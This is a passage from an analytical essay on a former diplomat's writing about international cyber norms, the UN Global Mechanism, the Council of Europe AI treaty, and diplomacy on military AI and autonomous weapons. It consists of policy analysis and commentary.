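The next expert group failed in 2017 because its members disagreed about how international law applies. The United States and Britain wanted to spell out how the laws of war would work in cyberspace, while Russia and China did not want rules for a kind of conflict that they said should not happen. In 2018 the Assembly passed two competing resolutions. The Russian one set up an open-ended working group (OEWG), which any member state could join, and the American one set up another GGE. Both bodies adopted reports in 2021. According to UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026), holding two sets of talks raised worries about scarce resources, particularly for smaller states, and contributed to calls for a single process. A second OEWG met from 2021 to July 2025 and agreed to create a permanent forum, the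 "Global Mechanism".

### Faster than the diplomats

Meyer argued in Bern that states had militarised cyberspace quickly and with almost no public debate, while diplomacy moved at a "leisurely" pace. He traced this to the intelligence agencies, which had long broken into foreign networks to copy information. When armed forces began developing ways to damage networks, they worked closely with the agencies and adopted their secrecy. American intelligence knew of only a few states with offensive capabilities in 2007 and of more than 30 a decade later.

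He also believed governments had given little thought to retaliation. By his account, after cyber attacks on Iran's nuclear programme and oil industry, Iranian units hit the Saudi oil company Aramco and destroyed data on 30,000 computers. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, much of it to private companies. It relied on a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency.

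He said the UN's expert groups risked giving the impression that someone was dealing with all this while states behaved much as before. *UN Norms*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, is more generous. It credits the groups with an essential first step, placing cyberspace under the UN Charter and existing international law, but it too says the talks now need new ideas.

In 2018 Meyer suggested leaving espionage aside, because states are unlikely to negotiate about it, and concentrating on restraining destructive operations. This makes political sense, but it fits badly with the scholar Ben Buchanan's point, which Meyer quoted in the same talk, that a defender can hardly tell spying from preparation for war. If so, a state caught with its code in a foreign power grid can always claim that it was only spying, and a rule against destruction applies only after the damage has happened.

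The 2015 norm on critical infrastructure has much the same gap. It covers activity that "intentionally damages" such infrastructure or impairs its operation, but only if the activity violates the state's obligations under international law, which states still interpret differently. In *Global Cyber Security*, Meyer (2026) cited malware planted in an adversary's power grid, transport controls or water systems as his example of how states ignore the norms. A government could answer that dormant malware damages nothing. Meyer is surely right that planting it goes against the norm's purpose, but anyone judging a particular case would want a clearer text.

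### The cyber peer review

In October 2019, ICT4Peace called on governments, especially those with offensive cyber capabilities, to confirm publicly that they would respect the norm on critical infrastructure. Meyer repeated the call at the UN that December and said the promise should hold at all times, not only in war. He wanted states to carry out the existing norms rather than add new ones, except for a ban on cyber operations against nuclear weapon complexes. He warned that without some means of holding states to account, the norms could end up as a "to do" list.

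The plan he signed on 1 March 2020 proposed a review of states' conduct in cyberspace, modelled on the Universal Periodic Review, in which states at the UN Human Rights Council examine the human rights record of every UN member about once every four and a half years. The cyber review would cover fewer states and examine them more often, perhaps annually. It would begin with states that had declared an offensive cyber capability in their armed forces or foreign intelligence agencies. Meyer put their number at about 30.

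Each state under review would first report on its foreign cyber activity and on how it was carrying out the UN norms. Companies, NGOs and others could submit their own accounts of its conduct, and a secretariat would publish everything. Three states from outside the group of 30 would then question the government for half a day and write a report with findings and recommendations. The government could reply in writing. The report and reply would go to an oversight body, possibly the First Committee, which would spend an hour on each state every year in a webcast session where other governments and outside organisations could also speak.

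Under the plan, a state that had broken the norms would face a critical report and public embarrassment, but no penalties. Meyer presented the review as a chance for states to reassure others that they use their capabilities lawfully, which is probably the only way to persuade them to accept it.

The choice of states is a weakness, because a government could avoid review by never declaring an offensive capability. Meyer's figure of 30 is close to the American estimate of how many states had one, but he had said in Bern that several were reluctant to admit it, so the group under review would probably have been smaller. Choosing reviewers from outside the group would stop rivals from judging each other, but those governments may know less about such operations.

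Governments mostly ignored the plan. Mexico had already suggested a milder measure, regular reports by states on how they were carrying out the norms, and Meyer meant his review to build on that. In ICT4Peace's *Accountability*, he wrote that when some 44 governments commented on the first OEWG's draft report in 2020, he found no mention of accountability apart from one indirect reference by Argentina. The final report of March 2021 did not contain the word. It kept only the idea of national reports, as a voluntary survey that states could use to share information on capacity building, meaning help for countries that lack cyber skills and institutions. ICT4Peace (2022) put the lack of accountability first on its list of priorities for the second OEWG, which did not adopt a peer review either.

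### Secrecy and attribution

The most likely reason for this silence is that a government cannot report on operations it does not admit to. Meyer points out that the United States and Israel have never officially claimed responsibility for Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges in Iran. He also noted in Bern that the 2015 experts, by encouraging states to share information about software flaws, were asking them to give up the flaws that offensive operations depend on. A state's report to the reviewers would therefore probably consist of general policy and assurances about the law.

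Meyer's answer is to use outside evidence. ICT4Peace proposed an independent network of technical experts, companies, academics and civil society groups that would investigate attacks and check each other's conclusions about who was responsible. By February 2020 it had launched a pilot. The CyberPeace Institute, which focuses on the victims of cyberattacks, welcomed the idea. Reviewers could receive the network's findings alongside the state's own report, so the review would not depend entirely on the government's account. Stuxnet offers some reason to think this could work, since private security firms exposed it well before American officials leaked details. But an accused government could still deny everything, and the reviewers could not force it to open its files.

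In *The Weaponization of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN*, published by CIPS in October 2025, Meyer considered the simpler option of letting states accuse each other in the new forum. He still preferred a systematic review because he thought that such accusations would be hard to sustain and that adversaries could dismiss them as disinformation.

He was right about the accusations. At the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026, Italy raised attacks on Ukraine's civilian infrastructure. Russia replied that such charges were baseless and that some delegations had come to repeat propaganda, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Russia could give the same reply to a panel of three reviewers. The review would still have the advantage that every state in the group would take its turn, so being examined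 would not in itself be an accusation.

Even a review of this kind depends on states taking part. ISHR's *A packed Third Committee session, the US snubbing its UPR* (2026), a newsletter from a human rights organisation, reports that the United States skipped its own Universal Periodic Review, the process Meyer took as his model. A major power could also skip a review that dealt with its secret operations.

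### The Global Mechanism

Meyer welcomed the Global Mechanism but did not expect it to solve the problem of enforcement. In his October 2025 article, he was pleased that the UN would finally have a permanent body on state conduct in cyberspace, with an annual plenary, two working groups and more room for NGOs than before. He also wrote that it had an "accountability deficit", and that without a review some states would probably go on violating the norms. Three months later, he hoped that the mechanism would become more than a discussion forum and take on peer review itself.

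The General Assembly established the Global Mechanism in December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first plenary, chaired by Egriselda López of El Salvador, in New York from 20 to 24 July. UNIDIR's *GM summaries* records that delegates adopted agendas for the 2026 and 2027 plenaries. López confirmed Australia and Egypt as leaders of the working group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands as leaders of the one on capacity building. Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who argued that the members should have chosen the leaders. None of these decisions created a way to review what states do. The working groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026.

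Meyer was too hopeful about access for NGOs. In a paper with 42 co-sponsors, Canada and Chile had proposed that a state objecting to an organisation should give its reasons in a public letter, and that members could settle the matter by majority vote. The rules states adopted make giving reasons voluntary and have the chair consult the objectors for up to three months. Meyer thought even this much openness might deter arbitrary objections. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants, and that the chair's consultations changed nobody's position. This also matters for his peer review, which relies on outside organisations for evidence that governments will not supply.

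The Global Mechanism also decides by consensus. Meyer has attacked that rule for years at the Conference on Disarmament (CD), but he views it more favourably here. In January 2026 he wrote that the effort to reach consensus was painful but had "the great benefit of universal support for the outcome". He has some grounds for this view, since consensus bodies produced the 11 norms and the Mechanism itself while the CD produced no treaty.

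A peer review, however, would need the consent of the states under review. States also disagree about what the Mechanism is for. namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia used the July plenary to press for legally binding agreements, while other states want to carry out the norms they already have. Meyer's foundation told the first OEWG in 2020 that it would welcome binding bans on some offensive operations but thought voluntary measures more feasible in the near term. Members are to reassess how the Mechanism works at its first review conference, provisionally planned for 2031.

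## Artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons, since 2023

Meyer began writing about artificial intelligence recently, and he approaches it as a former negotiator. He mostly wants to know which governments wrote a set of rules, whom the rules bind, and whether anyone checks that governments follow them. He says little about how the technology works.

### The Ottawa conference of 2023

On 20 October 2023 the Canadian Pugwash Group and the Centre for International Policy Studies (CIPS) held a one-day conference on new technologies and security at the University of Ottawa. One of its five panels covered AI and autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Meyer spoke on outer space and was not on that panel, according to the CIPS proceedings, *The Security Challenges of Emerging Technologies* (2023). His biography there lists his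 subjects as nuclear disarmament, space and cyber security.

Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, told the AI panel that such weapons had already reached the battlefield. She cited an unconfirmed claim in a 2021 UN report that someone had used a Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating forces in Libya, perhaps the first attack with an AI weapon. The manufacturer said the drone had autonomous capabilities, while Turkish officials called it semi-autonomous. Marijan explained that companies want to advertise autonomy and governments want to appear to stay within accepted norms. Inspectors under any treaty would therefore be unable to rely on either description.

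She also asked who would be accountable if such a weapon attacked civilians by mistake. States had discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, but the talks had stalled, partly because CCW decisions require consensus. Austria had just submitted a resolution on the subject to the General Assembly's First Committee, where states can vote.

The other speaker, Srdjan Vucetic of the University of Ottawa, discussed the contest between the United States and China. He thought the United States led in talent, its arms industry and battlefield data, including data from Ukraine and Israel. He also warned that AI weapons could cancel out American military advantages. In the discussion afterwards, participants noted that China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons offensively but not defensively, a distinction that is hard to make.

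Canada's own position was also unclear. The government had once instructed its foreign minister to support negotiations on a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, but it did little about this and later dropped the instruction from ministers' mandate letters. Participants had heard that the policy still applied because nobody had said otherwise.

### The first AI treaty

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature. Its members had negotiated the treaty with 11 observer states, including Canada. Meyer assessed the treaty for OpenCanada in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, which ICT4Peace republished that December. By then ten states and the European Union had signed it.

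Parties to the treaty must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they decide for themselves how to do so. Meyer expected them to differ widely. He wrote that one government might regard AI-generated attack advertisements as a threat to democracy, while another might see them as ordinary campaigning.

He was more critical of the treaty's exemptions. One covers activities that protect a state's "national security interests", a phrase he called "particularly elastic" because a government could apply it to almost anything, even steel tariffs. Another covers national defence, so people worried about military AI have to look to a different agreement.

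The treaty also has limited requirements for private companies. Its main duties apply to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state only has to "address" the risks and impacts of their activities. Meyer thought this might disappoint people who wanted tighter control, since private firms dominate AI, but that the negotiators may not have been able to get more. States can choose to apply the treaty's principles to private companies as well. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records declarations by Norway and the European Union that they will do so, the EU through its own AI Act. Ukraine chose the looser option and promised "other appropriate measures".

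Meyer also found the arrangements for checking on governments weak. Each party must report within two years of joining and "periodically" after that, but without a common template, a government can largely decide what to include. The parties have no fixed schedule of meetings. He had made much the same complaints about the NPT and the cyber norms, although he did not propose a peer review this time.

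### Who was at the table

Meyer's main worry was that the treaty would divide states, as the Council of Europe's earlier convention on cybercrime had done. That convention, from 2001, was also the first treaty on its subject. It had 76 parties when he wrote, but few in some parts of Asia and Africa, and China, Russia, India, Indonesia and Egypt had never signed it. He attributed this to the fact that states generally want to help negotiate the treaties they join. Governments eventually started again at the UN, where they agreed on the text of a second cybercrime treaty in August 2024.

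The comparison is useful, but 76 parties is a good result for a treaty written by a regional organisation. It is also unclear whether China and Russia stayed away because they were excluded from the talks. Meyer expected some governments to dislike the AI treaty's emphasis on human rights and democracy. Those governments would probably have used the negotiations to weaken the text, so a UN treaty might gain members but lose some of its content.

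Meyer cited a report by a UN advisory body, *Governing AI for Humanity*, to show how uneven participation in AI governance already was. He wrote that only seven states had adopted all the existing documents on the subject, while 118 had adopted none. The report mentions hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles, but these figures cover only a sample of seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them and 118, mostly in the Global South, in none. The sample leaves out a 2021 UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024.

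Meyer's numbers are therefore correct, but they leave out the UN texts. The omission matters because those are the texts that the 118 countries had a chance to help write. The figures still support his narrower point that developing countries were largely missing from initiatives begun outside the UN.

### What became of the treaty

Meyer expected the treaty to enter into force early in 2025, because it needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. But by late October 2026 only the European Union had ratified it, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced that May. The treaty had 21 signatories by then, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The United States signed under President Biden, but the Trump administration's hostility to AI regulation makes American ratification unlikely.

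He was more accurate about Canada, writing that there was no reason to doubt it would sign. The foreign minister, Mélanie Joly, announced the signature on 11 February 2025 in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Canada had not ratified the treaty as of October 2026.

It is too early to test his larger prediction, that states outside the original negotiations would be hard to persuade. Apart from the EU, the only signatories from outside the Council of Europe are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. However, the Council of Europe (2025) explained that countries from the rest of the world become eligible to join only once the treaty is in force, so their absence so far is not evidence of whether they want to join.

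### The Paris summit

Canada signed the treaty on the second day of the AI Action Summit in Paris, which France had convened for governments, companies and civil society groups from more than 100 countries. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Meyer asked whether the meeting could begin to bring order to the many competing declarations and standards on AI, and concluded that there was still a long way to go. A working group on governance had met for seven months beforehand, with members from 29 states and from technology companies, international organisations and civil society. It reported that its discussion of making different standards compatible had been "inconclusive".

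About 60 states endorsed the final statement, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. Meyer was most troubled that the United States and Britain did not. He regarded both as leading AI powers, and a common framework without them would leave out much of the industry. He found the American refusal easy to explain, since Vice President J.D. Vance had warned at the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

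Britain's position was harder to explain, because it had hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. A government spokesman said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Meyer wondered whether Britain's real aim was to protect its "special relationship" with the United States.

He gave no evidence for this guess. His article supports part of the British explanation, since he complained that the statement gave little guidance on how or where states should work on AI governance. But the security objection is a little less convincing, because five months earlier Britain had signed the Council of Europe treaty, which leaves out national security altogether. Even so, a wish to please Washington is only one possible reason.

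China did endorse the statement. Meyer thought China saw an opportunity to lead on AI governance, and that the absence of the United States and Britain made its signature more conspicuous. This is plausible too, although China gave up very little by signing a general, non-binding statement.

Canada's prime minister attended in person, and Canada endorsed the statement. Meyer noted that the prime minister avoided the difficult governance questions and talked mainly about Canada's appeal as a business partner. Meyer doubted that Canada would give the subject much attention during its G7 presidency that year.

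At the summit the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, pointed instead to the Global Digital Compact, which all UN members had accepted in September 2024. It called for a scientific panel on AI and a regular "global dialogue" among governments. Meyer compared this to appointing a royal commission to study a problem, though he thought it at least kept states in agreement that the problem needed attention.

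The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. That answers Meyer's complaint about who gets to take part, but not yet his complaint about results. The next session is not until May 2027.

### Three dangers to nuclear stability

Meyer connected AI with his older subjects when the international Pugwash movement met in Hiroshima on 5 November 2025. In *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Weapons*, Meyer (2025) argued that space, cyber and AI technologies could each worsen the existing danger from nuclear weapons.

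In space, the danger comes from attacks on the early-warning satellites that nuclear-armed states use to detect missile launches. If one of these satellites stopped working in a crisis, its owner might think a nuclear attack had begun. Meyer favoured requiring states to give notice and obtain consent before bringing a satellite close to another state's. He also thought a proposed ban on interfering with any satellite that serves a country's nuclear forces would be useful but hard to verify.

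Cyber operations could disrupt the computers and communication links through which leaders control nuclear forces. Spying is hard to distinguish from preparation for an attack, so a government that found an intruder in these systems might assume an attack was coming. Some arms control specialists have therefore proposed banning offensive cyber operations against nuclear forces, as Meyer did at a conference at the UN in 2019. He said that none of the states able to carry out the idea had taken it up.

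He had less to propose on AI. He observed that the UN had so far talked mostly about conventional weapons, although everyone was aware that states might use AI to operate nuclear forces. He cited only one relevant promise, made when Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. He said he would welcome a similar joint statement from the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France).

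He then questioned his own suggestion, asking without answering whether we can assume that commanders have "meaningful agency" when they may rely on AI systems for advice, even if states promise that a human will decide. A pledge of human control covers the final order, but not the software a commander uses to understand the situation and the options. A commander with a few minutes to judge a warning might have little basis for overruling the system, and the state could still truthfully say that a human had decided.

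Commanders have relied on computers to warn them of attack for decades, so this is partly an old problem. AI could make it worse by recommending what to do as well as reporting what sensors have detected. A useful pledge would have to cover those recommendations too, perhaps by requiring that commanders have independent information and enough time to question the advice. Meyer did not go into this detail.

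### The votes on military AI

The day after he spoke, the First Committee voted on a resolution about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. It called on nuclear-armed states to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of these weapons, and passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against it.

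The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. It passed by 166 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but now said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control of a critical technology. This objection concerns the UN's role and does not show that the United States has given up the principle Biden accepted. Even so, the votes made the joint statement Meyer wanted look less likely.

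The broader resolution led to the UN's first meeting devoted to military AI, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants insisted that humans must make decisions about nuclear weapons. Participants also discussed the problem Meyer had raised in Hiroshima, mostly in connection with conventional war. They heard about systems that recommend courses of action to commanders, and about the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces find targets in Iran earlier that year. Many worried that such tools speed up decisions, leaving less time for human judgment.

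The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure, and participants agreed on little except that they should keep talking. Meyer had said in Hiroshima that it was too early to predict whether the new UN processes would produce significant results, and this was still true after the June meeting.

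### Autonomous weapons

When Meyer discussed autonomous weapons in his Hiroshima remarks, he mainly described the deadlock in the CCW. Some states and campaigners, such as the Stop Killer Robots coalition, want a ban on fully autonomous weapons, while states interested in the military uses of AI resist one. Meyer said that some governments, frustrated with the consensus rule, were looking to the General Assembly instead. He did not urge them on in these remarks, though his writing on the Conference on Disarmament might suggest he would, and he did not call for a ban himself.

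Meyer said that the CCW talks had achieved little beyond a general affirmation of the need for "meaningful human control". That is roughly right, but it overstates the agreement on wording. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, write that only some states consider meaningful human control a legal requirement. All the states in the expert group had accepted that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2025 most states came to favour a vaguer phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but India and Israel had reservations even about that.

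The same chapter describes other disputes. Many states support prohibiting autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restricting the rest, but they disagree about which weapons belong in each group. States also disagree about how to define autonomous weapons, and a narrower definition would leave them free to develop more kinds. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the rules to cover only "lethal" systems, while most states feared that this would leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the rules to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets themselves, which would exclude guided missiles.

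In September 2025, 42 states declared they were ready to move to negotiations within the CCW. Canada was not among them, but France, Germany, Norway and several other NATO members were, so NATO membership does not explain its absence. The *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls the Canadian approach "studied ambiguity". Canada has spoken in favour of banning fully autonomous weapons, but has avoided concrete support for negotiating new binding rules. Meyer often criticises his former ministry for this kind of behaviour, but in Hiroshima he did not mention Canadian policy.

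On 21 November 2026, the parties to the CCW agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Russia's opposition weakened the outcome.

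In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year. Campaigners called the new mandate watered down. Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Meyer had made the same complaint about cyberspace in 2018.

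The decision goes further than Meyer's account of the deadlock would suggest, since the parties now have a text to write and a deadline. But all 128 parties must still accept the result. The Conference on Disarmament reached a similar point in 2009, when its members agreed to negotiate on fissile material but never started.
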